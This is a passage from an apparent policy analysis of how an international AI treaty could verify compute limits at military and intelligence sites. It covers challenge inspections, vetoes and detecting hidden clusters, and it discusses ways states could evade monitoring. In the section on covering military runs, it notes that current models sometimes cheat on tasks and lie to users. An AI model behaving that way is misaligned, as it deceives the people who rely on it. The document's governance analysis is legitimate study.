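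Either the American or the Chinese inspectors can refuse the run or demand changes, and the draft doesn't require them to give a reason. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. The Technical Body also agrees in advance on small changes the navy may make during the run, and the navy reports each change when it makes it.

Once training starts, the Technical Body can monitor it, ask for copies of the model (even the finished one) and pause the run for as long as it thinks necessary. The United States and China can each veto a pause, but France can't. After training, the Technical Body can test the model at its own facilities.

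Sonar recordings could reveal what French equipment can hear and where that equipment is. Inspectors can remember sensitive data even if they can't take a copy with them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, contrasts them with software, which both sides can read line by line to make sure that it doesn't store or send anything it shouldn't.

The copies of the model are a bigger problem. Article IV forbids inspectors to remove data but requires the navy to hand over copies of the model on request. Article X requires the Technical Body to give Washington and Beijing all the information it receives. Article XIII, however, bars parties from accessing models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. Scher and colleagues don't explain which article prevails. The specific rule on models should probably override the general duty to share, but a navy would want the treaty to state this explicitly.

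For the two leading powers, the procedure is close to a ban. An American intelligence agency could hardly show Chinese inspectors a data set of messages intercepted from China. It would either not apply or break the rules, so in practice the limit for its secret work would be 10²² FLOP. People who want less military AI may welcome this, but it would surprise a government that thought it was accepting a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

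### Lighter monitoring at sensitive sites

The draft provides for continuous checks on what declared chips are doing, in addition to the approval of individual runs. Inspectors may use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Article VII(5) lets the Technical Body vary these methods according to how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for those admitted.

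Scher and colleagues give two reasons for monitoring some data centres more closely than others. Large data centres that previously trained leading models need more attention. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, so a less invasive kind would make the agreement easier for them to accept. Scher and colleagues admit that different rules for different sites "might hurt the viability of the agreement if it is viewed as unfair". For example, a company with foreign inspectors in its server room would have good reason to complain if a nearby air force base had only cameras and a power meter.

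Some of the methods would suit a military site well. Simulations of nuclear weapons generally need long, precise numbers, whereas AI training uses short ones. The Technical Body can restrict the number formats that chips use, so a weapons laboratory could keep simulating explosions on a machine that was poor at training. An intelligence agency that only wanted to run existing models could accept connections between its chips that were too slow for training. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody had removed the restrictions, but they wouldn't have to read anything secret.

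Other methods would be harder for a defence ministry to accept. Rerunning its work to check it would require access to its data. The draft also mentions devices that would let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely, which would give foreign governments a say in when the ministry's computers work.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for checking a site without entering it. Inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving certain missile plants and x-ray some of them. According to Scher and colleagues, similar checks on a data centre's power, heat and network traffic would provide some clues, but probably not enough assurance on their own.

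Article VII(5) sets no minimum level of access. Article VII(3) partly makes up for this by requiring chips to stay off if the Technical Body can't get enough assurance about their use. A ministry that kept inspectors out could therefore, in principle, lose the use of its chips. But the United States and China could veto such a decision about their own sites. Lighter monitoring also doesn't clearly remove the need for foreign inspectors to approve runs above 10²² FLOP in person. The French navy, for example, might have automated monitoring for most of the year but still need Chinese officials on the base for every training run above that threshold.

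### Challenge inspections and the veto

These arrangements work only at declared sites. For suspected secret sites, the draft provides challenge inspections. Any party with credible information can request one, and the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another party can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The Technical Body chooses the inspectors from lists prepared in advance, and both the suspected country and the one that requested the inspection must accept them.

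Twenty-four hours' notice leaves fairly little time to hide a violation. Someone could drive away with three servers in a van, enough for an illegal cluster, but the searches at the gate should catch that. Staff could erase an illegal model, though the undeclared chips would still be a violation. But the suspected party may get more warning if its accuser starts with the ordinary dispute procedure, which gives it five days to explain itself.

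Inspectors can carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year on each party's territory, unless the Council agrees to change the number. The cap prevents harassment, but if a state spread its chips across a hundred hidden sites, inspecting them all would take five years, even if a rival knew every address.

The need for consensus is a much more serious weakness. The Council begins with only the United States and China, and the draft does not bar a member from voting on an inspection of its own territory. If China produced evidence of an undeclared data centre at an American air base, the United States could block the inspection by voting no. China could do the same for its own bases, and either country could protect an ally. Any new Council member would also have a veto. In its 2026 summary, MIRI keeps the unanimity rule and describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" those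 two countries.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the draft's challenge inspections, has almost the opposite voting rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Convention's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year without a vote. MIRI's first version of the draft let a majority overrule the two powers.

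The obvious improvement would be to take away a member's vote on inspections of its own territory. With a council of two, China alone would then decide whether to inspect American sites, and the United States whether to inspect Chinese ones. This is close to what New START did, and the cap of 20 would limit abuse. The suspected country would also have to accept any inspector on the agreed list, because otherwise it could reject them all. The best argument against the change is that the two governments might refuse to sign without a veto, and the agreement is worth little without them.

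A weaker improvement would be to treat a veto as evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that states could presume that a party refusing to cooperate has something to hide, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked to inspect two sites in North Korea, which refused, saying they were military. The inspectors didn't get in, but the IAEA's board declared North Korea in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the United States or China could cast a veto without breaching the treaty.

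### Intelligence, informers and force

The draft gives parties three ways to act when the Council is deadlocked. The first is to watch each other through their own intelligence services, using "national technical means" such as satellites. Parties promise not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide violations. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START contain similar protections.

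MIRI's definition of national technical means also includes cyber and signals intelligence. A ban on interfering with these could be read literally to mean that a defence ministry must leave its networks open to a rival's hackers. The ban protects only methods consistent with international law, but governments disagree about whether peacetime hacking is lawful and would have to settle this before signing.

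Intelligence is more likely to show that a building exists than what its chips are doing. Scher and colleagues concede that states may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities. Smaller countries would also depend heavily on the two leading powers, which are the only parties entitled to all of the Technical Body's information.

Whistleblowers can report activity that satellites can't detect. The draft protects them, including public officials and contractors, from dismissal and prosecution, and parties offer asylum to them and their families. This is a big promise for classified work, since most countries treat passing military secrets to foreigners as a serious crime. If the United States prosecuted an officer for revealing an illegal run, it would violate the agreement, but it could veto a finding against itself, so the officer would be safer leaving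 the country before reporting the run.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Military projects select people for their loyalty and divide the work so that few know all of it. But even a carefully divided project needs many staff, and some may share the fear of superintelligence that led to the agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that leaders publicly call covert AI development a serious offence, even when a superior orders it, which might help a reluctant officer refuse.

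As a last resort, Article XII lets a party with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence attack the computers without the Council's permission. The Council reviews the attack later, but it decides by consensus, so an attacker with a seat could veto any criticism of itself. A government might therefore find it legally easier to bomb a suspected site than to get an inspector into it. This seems the wrong way round, since an inspection might show that the suspicion was mistaken.

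The threat of force could still persuade a small country to admit inspectors. It is much less credible between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, and the veto protects the sites of these same countries.

### What the other drafts provide

The other drafts all give far less detail. Miotti's treaty leaves access to later negotiations, so it gives nobody an immediate right to enter a military base. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on audits, probably by the government's own institute. ControlAI's licensing brief has no rule for government sites, and Scholefield and colleagues mention no inspections when they describe Bilge's treaty.

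*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares how eight plans would find hidden computing capacity. Miotti's plan would use satellites, aircraft and data on power consumption, but not whistleblowers or interviews. Aguirre's plan includes none of the eight methods in the comparison. Even if these methods found a suspicious building, an inspectorate would still need a legal right to enter it.

### Which clusters can be found from outside

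The size of a cluster largely determines whether another country can find it. Scher and colleagues rate each detection method by the number of H100-equivalents at the site and set target dates for registering all clusters above each size. The training times in the table assume 8-bit numbers and half the chips' top speed.

| H100-equivalents | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Whistleblowers | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
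|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Somewhat useful | Not rated useful | Very useful | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | Not rated useful | Not rated useful | Very useful | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | Not rated useful | Not rated useful | Very useful | 2 years | Year 2 |

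Most of the targets fall just before a cluster of that size could reach the general ban's threshold. But the agreement gives governments only 120 days to declare every covered cluster. Scher and colleagues expect the smallest ones to take two years, so a government could miss the deadline without trying to hide anything.

Large data centres are hard to hide partly because they use so much power. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need seven megawatts before cooling. A site like that has large electrical equipment and gives off heat that satellites can detect. A government might bury the power lines, but the digging would be slow and visible to satellites. It could also put the chips in a factory that already used a lot of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter.

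A thousand chips need 0.7 megawatts, which a large military base could probably hide in its normal electricity use. Sixteen chips need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Fences, guards and closed airspace would not reveal a data centre at a base either, because bases have them anyway.

Sales records could reveal sites that are invisible from the air. Even a secret government project probably got its chips through a traceable supplier. But Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and those would be harder to trace.

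Governments may also hide chips before the agreement takes effect. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, worries that the United States and China would each "siphon a bit off to the side" for a secret project. Longer negotiations would give them more time to do this. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal a cluster hidden on the seabed.

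In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume, to be cautious, that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, finding all the big data centres won't be enough to detect every large training run.

### Nuclear submarines and chemical weapons

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with military secrets before. Countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on their nuclear material. Paragraph 14 of the standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, lets a government take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives. The usual example is submarine fuel. *Legal Foundations of Safeguards*, from the American national laboratory PNNL, summarises the paragraph as a rule for material used in "Non-peaceful Activities".

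The government must agree with the IAEA on timing and reporting, and tell it how much material is involved. But the IAEA has no power to approve the military activity and no right to classified information about it. According to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023), the IAEA's head originally proposed requiring its board to approve such uses. The final text requires an agreement with "the Agency" and doesn't mention the board.

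Rauf (2023), a former IAEA official, calls the paragraph a "loop hole" and describes a bad-tempered board meeting about it in November 2021. Two months earlier, Australia had announced AUKUS, its plan to get nuclear submarines with American and British help. A 2025 IAEA circular reports critics' objections that the plan would transfer weapon-grade uranium outside safeguards. Rauf adds that no navy with such fuel wants inspectors within ten kilometres of its fleet.

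A clause like the submarine-fuel exemption in an AI treaty would let a ministry take 10,000 H100s out of monitoring for code-breaking, as long as it reported how many and for how long. This would be much riskier than exempting submarine fuel. The fuel stays in a reactor for years, and a navy would have to remove and process it to make a bomb. The chips could switch to training within minutes and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours. MIRI's draft rightly omits such a clause, though many defence ministries would ask for one.

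The IAEA has not had to solve the hardest part of the problem either, because the weapons laboratories of the United States and China are outside its inspection system. Both countries are among the five recognised nuclear powers, which choose the civilian sites they open to inspectors. Nuclear inspectors also have a technical advantage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that detectors at a border can pick up radioactive material but not AI chips.

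The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent, because it applies the same rules to every member and allows challenge inspections of military sites. It protects secrets through "managed access". The host must let inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it can remove papers, cover equipment and limit which rooms they enter. It can also restrict sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. If the host keeps inspectors away from something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the thing is harmless.

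Managed access also lets the host cover its computers and log them off. This hardly hinders a chemical weapons inspector, who looks for evidence in tanks and pipes, but an AI inspector needs evidence from the computers themselves. If the machines were covered and switched off, an AI inspector could count the chips and look at the cables but couldn't tell what the chips had been doing. MIRI's draft requires inspectors to protect sensitive information and pass on only what is relevant, but it doesn't list what a host may cover.

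The Chemical Weapons Convention's strong inspection rules have been little tested, as no country asked for a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. The American law that implements the Convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, a veto the treaty itself doesn't allow. The United States might well want a similar veto in an AI agreement.

### Checking a secret run without reading it

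The rule on chemical samples suggests a better approach for AI, which is to give inspectors only a yes or no answer. Harack describes a possible method, in which the hardware produces a digital fingerprint of the code and data while a ministry trains its model. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but if the ministry changed them later, they would no longer match it.

The ministry then takes the real code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides guard. Software there confirms that the code and data match the fingerprint, runs the inspectors' tests and releases only the results. The inspectors can also keep their tests secret, so that the ministry cannot train its model to pass them.

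Simpler forms of this already exist. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated one with the AI company Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, using data the participants didn't want to show each other. Harack thinks current technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but wouldn't trust it with state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break it. A more robust system would take a few years of work.

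Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and that a treaty may have to cover those uses. They conclude that governments couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, which would be late 2031 if they started now. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI in weapons. They also recommend keeping AI hardware away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors have less reason to visit them.

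Baker and colleagues are optimistic too, with reservations. They describe six mostly independent ways to check large-scale computing:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Governments could use the last three fairly soon. A determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and some of those methods need new hardware.

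These findings don't carry over easily to MIRI's limits. Baker and colleagues consider only computing that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months, using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would do about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the amount at which MIRI's ban begins. The French navy's six-day run is about a twentieth of that. Baker and colleagues warn that checking smaller amounts of computing would need more precise and more intrusive methods. Sensors, for example, might not distinguish a small illegal job from ordinary measurement error.

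## What a compute limit fails to cover

Even if inspectors could count every operation in a military data centre, they would know only how much computation went into training a model. That figure becomes a poorer guide to the model's abilities every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with fewer operations. A limit on new training also leaves armed forces with the models they already have, and they could get more out of those models by running them for longer or training them a little further.

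### Better training methods

Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year. That figure comes from a 2024 study, whose lead author has since published a higher one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a sixth each year.

Newer models do better partly because they use more compute and partly because their developers use better methods. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score. They then looked at three families of Llama models from Meta. Within each family, Meta used the same methods at different sizes, so the differences in score should come from compute. Their formula is:

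C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the capability score, F is the training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The Llama families gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score falls each year by a factor of:

exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9

The table shows how much compute a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be worth, measured by today's methods, if progress continued at either rate.

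| Years from now | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

After four years at the lower rate, the run would achieve what takes 81 times as much compute today, which is equal to four GPT-4 training runs. At the higher rate, it would achieve what takes about 1,300 times as much, which exceeds even the 10²⁷ FLOP cap in Keep the Future Human.

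To keep the same capability out of reach, negotiators would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.2 × 10²² at the lower rate or 7.7 × 10²⁰ at the higher one. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could reach the first of these lower limits in nine days and the second in 14 hours.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, which would compound to more than six-millionfold over four years. Two of the three Llama families give fourfold and fivefold, not far from MIRI's figure. The third gives twentyfold, which Ho and colleagues found suspicious but had no strong reason to exclude.

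Efficiency may also improve more slowly for small runs than for large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of a method that makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If real methods behave like this, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would weaken more slowly than the table suggests. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this.

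### How well compute still tracks capability

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, but Anthropic recently disclosed some of its own. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that most of its Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. A colleague of Kaplan's confirmed that the totals include post-training.

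Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP three years earlier, so these Claude models used less than five times as much. By the formula above, five times the compute adds about 0.27 points to a model's capability score. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 1.05 points higher than GPT-4, and the best Claude models of 2026 are more capable than GPT-5. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than larger training runs.

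Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more. Nesov guesses that one of them, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that newer methods could match it with 10²⁶. Among models trained around the same time, then, a larger run probably still produces a better model. This does not hold for models trained years apart, which is a problem for a treaty that might have to last for decades.

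How much the disclosure matters depends on the limit the treaty sets. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, and Kaplan's figures give no reason to think that anyone can yet train a leading model within it. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, they would close a hundredfold gap in about four years and two months. At sixfold a year, they would close it in about two years and seven months.

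Higher limits already look weaker. Keep the Future Human's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed most of the year's Claude models. ControlAI's licence threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably have covered some of them, but Anthropic hasn't published the exact compute totals needed to tell how many.

Anthropic used to support 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation, but it has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argues that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models, and wants regulators to also consider what a model can do and how much it speeds up AI research.

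OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first large training run. Better methods lower the loss just as extra compute does, so a loss limit wouldn't weaken as methods improve. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A defence ministry could take a civilian model and do all its military training at that stage without changing the pretraining loss.

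### Models that already exist

MIRI's draft, unlike Miotti's treaty, lets owners keep their existing large models, and its register lists only chips. A defence ministry that finished training a model a week before the agreement took effect could use it indefinitely. Governments would therefore have a reason to train the largest model they could during negotiations, and whoever was ahead on the starting date would keep much of that lead.

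Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that using existing systems didn't obviously seem enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once models could do much of the work of AI research, governments would need to control their use as well.

AI may already be making AI progress dramatically faster. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for such a speedup, which requires capabilities to be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from an assessment by METR, an outside evaluator, that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold.

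If Cotra is right, an agreement signed now on MIRI's terms would leave governments with models that can help find better training methods, and those methods would weaken the limit on new training. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would need controls on how people use existing models, since it is too late for an earlier starting date.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has a similar gap, since its main power is to pause development, which would not affect finished models. ControlAI's licensing brief goes further by giving an AI Safety Board the power to shut down models and applications, apparently regardless of when the models were trained.

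### Running a model for longer

None of the drafts counts inference toward its training threshold. Inference takes about a third as many operations per token as training. With the compute that DeepSeek used to train V3, a ministry could have the finished model process about 44 trillion tokens.

A trained model can perform noticeably better when it uses more computing power to answer a question. In 2024 OpenAI tested its o1 model on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students. The model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. The model's parameters were the same each time. The first nine-point gain took 64 times as much computing, but an intelligence agency might readily use that much on an important question.

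Ho and colleagues provide more recent evidence. Every model that raised their record score after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which does more computing before it answers. The record rose by 0.35 points a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 points a year afterwards. Greater computing during inference can't explain all of the increase in pace, because developers also train reasoning models differently and the faster pace began some months before the first of them appeared.

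MIRI's draft allows inference on existing models, and its Technical Body may slow chips or their connections only to distinguish inference from training. A navy with 10,000 declared H100s could therefore run an existing model on them all year. *Keep the Future Human* limits only how fast each model runs, so it has much the same gap.

The research rules also have a gap. Article VIII restricts better methods for "training general-purpose AI systems". The commentary by Scher and colleagues would also ban advances in inference, such as a technique that gets better answers from an unchanged model. The article probably doesn't cover such a technique, and an agency that had invented one would no doubt rely on the article rather than the commentary.

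### Small fine-tuning runs

Under MIRI's draft, a government must report a fine-tuning run of 5 × 10²² FLOP and get American and Chinese approval before it starts, but a run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP requires neither a report nor approval. The smaller run is still large for fine-tuning. It could train a model with as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 on about 22 billion tokens, or the text of roughly 170,000 books.

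Useful fine-tuning can take far less compute than MIRI's reporting threshold. In the s1 experiment, published in 2025, researchers from Stanford University and elsewhere trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems with worked solutions. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/400 of the threshold. The model's score on the AIME rose from 27% to 50%, then to 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer. The original model probably had much of this ability already, so the result doesn't show that a developer could add every skill with so little compute.

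Armed forces could therefore adapt AI to most military work without international supervision. An army could take a general model that predates the agreement and train it on its own manuals, maintenance records and intelligence reports. If it used 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, it could legally put the result into service without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues might not object, because they aim to prevent superintelligence, and a program that plans supply convoys is far from that. But a government that joined to slow a rival's military AI would get much less than it expected.

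ControlAI's application licence could cover the army's model if the licensing law applied to the government, but approval would be automatic unless there was a significant gain in capability.

### Training at several sites

The FLOP limits apply to a run's total compute, wherever the chips are. MIRI's draft would ban a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP even if it were split evenly across twenty data centres. But inspectors at each site would see only a twentieth of the run, and some sites might be too small to have inspectors.

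Developers have already trained models this way in public. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s across three continents. The rule of thumb puts the training compute at 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is six times MIRI's reporting threshold but well below its threshold for a ban. A run a hundred times larger might not work as smoothly.

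Scher and colleagues would restrict research into distributed training methods if they "would enable ASI development outside of monitored facilities" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) or if their purpose is to evade the limits. The restriction can't remove methods that researchers have already published. Whether it covers a military project could also be disputed, because armed forces have ordinary reasons to spread their computers out, such as surviving an attack. A defence ministry could say, perhaps truthfully, that its work is meant to link two declared bases.

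The approval procedure is also written for a single site. Article IV requires inspectors to be "physically present at the training facility", but the draft doesn't explain how this works for a run split across ten bases, or across bases in two allied countries. Presumably inspectors must be at all of them, which would make distributed military runs very slow to approve.

### Banning research into better methods

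MIRI's main answer to algorithmic progress is to stop the research that causes it. Article VIII covers methods that would greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, along with the design of better AI chips. The Technical Body would classify this research as either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and open it to international review, and they would not conduct banned research or allow anyone else to.

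To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI specialists work, and place auditors in organisations that seem likely to break the rules. This might work reasonably well for companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work.

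Monitoring researchers would be much harder at a weapons laboratory, which would have to identify its AI specialists to a rival power and let that rival question them. The draft allows the researcher's own government to oversee the interview, and few people would admit to a secret project in front of one of its officials. Scher and colleagues concede that a small project might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Counting researchers is also becoming less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because a small team with plenty of chips for inference could do what used to take a large one.

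The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are less helpful than they seem. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors from publishing or using their inventions. Both laws restrict private researchers but let American weapons laboratories continue their work, whereas MIRI's draft needs to stop government laboratories as well.

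The draft's list of approved techniques would be easier to check in a classified programme, because inspectors already read the code of every declared run above 10²² FLOP, and the code is usually less sensitive than the data. An unfamiliar technique would itself be evidence of banned research. However, a laboratory could use an unlisted technique in any smaller run without an inspector seeing it, and better methods would steadily increase what such runs could do.

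### Lowering the limits in time

If research continues despite the ban, the compute limits have to be lowered. The yearly review in Miotti's treaty may be too slow for this, since the compute needed for a given capability could fall to a third or a sixth of its earlier level between reviews. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. In two months, the compute needed would fall by about 17% at the lower rate and 26% at the higher one, which is far easier to keep up with.

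The emergency power in MIRI's draft is better suited to sudden jumps in efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own. After a discovery like that, the 10²⁴ limit would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP to stay as strict. The Director-General could lower it the same day. He or she could also reduce the permitted size of unmonitored clusters and widen the research ban.

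But if the United States or China had made the discovery and wanted to use it, that country could withhold its consent and let the change lapse after thirty days. The country might not have to wait, because the draft doesn't make clear whether its general veto over the Technical Body applies during that time.

More basically, the Director-General can't respond to a discovery that a military laboratory has kept secret. The Technical Body would get some warning by testing the models that governments and companies train between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If runs of the same size kept producing better models, methods must have improved. But the Technical Body would have nothing to test from an army that kept all its runs below 10²² FLOP.

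Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the AI safety institutes could probably revise the threshold faster than a conference of governments. They would still need to know how much compute developers use and how capable the resulting models are. Companies are reluctant to reveal this, and defence ministries would be even more reluctant. The institutes would therefore set the threshold from civilian evidence, and a secret programme with better methods could train a dangerous model below it. Audits wouldn't catch that model, because they apply only to models above the threshold.

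### Banning capabilities at any level of compute

In theory, ControlAI's list of prohibited capabilities is the most complete of the remedies, since it covers efficient new models, old models, extra inference and small fine-tuning runs. But enforcing it requires someone to determine what a model can do.

Britain's AI Security Institute has stated that current tests can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. It might answer biology questions very well and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would prefer conclusive tests, such as a controlled trial with amateurs, but few defence ministries would let a regulator run one on a secret model.

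Two of the bans would also conflict with military work. ControlAI would ban AI systems from accessing outside networks, "even with authorisation", if the regulator judges the extent of the access unsafe. Armed forces want AI for hacking because it can get into other people's networks. The ban on AI that improves other AI would affect any ministry that used AI to speed up its own research.

| Remedy | What it could catch | What inspectors need to see | Inside a classified programme |
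|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research restrictions | Better methods; new ways to train at many sites | Researchers and their work | Very hard to check, especially for small teams |
| MIRI's approved techniques | New methods in runs above 10²² FLOP | Training code | Possible for declared runs |
| MIRI's emergency changes | Sudden advances | Evidence of the advance | Only if the advance becomes known |
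| Conditional AI Safety Treaty's revisions and audits | Gradual progress; dangerous models above the threshold | Compute totals and models | Probably left to the government's own institute |
| ControlAI's capability bans | Dangerous abilities at any level of compute | The model itself | Requires tests of a secret model |

A capability test also reveals much more about a defence ministry's model than a FLOP count does. A rival learns roughly how large the model is from the count, but might learn from the test that it can find submarines. The neutral data centre that Harack describes could reduce this problem by releasing only a yes or no answer, but even a yes on whether a model can break into a power grid would be valuable intelligence.

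## The case for and against placing military training under an international body

Secret training runs are hard to inspect, so a negotiator might leave armed forces out of the treaty, as most existing AI law does. People who would include them argue that the exemption would defeat the treaty's purpose, at least if that purpose is to stop anyone from losing control of a superintelligence.

### The case for covering military runs

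The main argument for including military training is that an AI system that escapes human control is equally dangerous whoever trained it. Scher and colleagues base this on how training works, since nobody can reliably put goals into a model by hand or read them from its parameters. Current models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users, even though their developers try to prevent it. A weapons laboratory that used the same methods would have the same problem, so Scher and colleagues want a halt to include "all relevant companies and governments".

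One argument for exempting armed forces is that they are more careful than companies. They vet their staff, keep their most secret networks off the internet and don't offer their models to the public. These precautions make theft and criminal misuse less likely. For someone mainly worried about those dangers, exempting armed forces would add fairly little risk, because models that anyone can download are the more urgent problem.

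Isolation helps much less against a loss of control. An army trains a model to use it, perhaps to direct weapons or break into an enemy's networks, and losing control of a model with those skills and connections would be especially dangerous. Secrecy also keeps out independent researchers who might notice a problem.

A second argument is that a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose when its training starts. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which sell similar models to the public. A treaty that covered only civilian training would have to classify each run by how people might later use the model.

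Supporters of an exemption can use this argument for their own side. If armed forces buy their models from companies, a treaty that limits companies will also limit military AI, without inspectors having to enter bases. This is a good reply as long as companies may train the models that armies want. Once a treaty stops them, a government that wants a larger model has a strong reason to train it in its own defence ministry.

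The exemption could also allow a company halfway through an illegal training run to finish it as a military project, with the same engineers and chips, by signing a contract with the defence ministry. The Soviet Union did the reverse, passing military work off as civilian, after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which permits work on germs for peaceful purposes. It ran much of its illegal weapons programme through Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and the Convention had no inspectors to check.

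Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An exempt defence programme might catch up even faster, since it could hire the people and take over the computers that the treaty had made idle.

### Certifying countries for civilian AI

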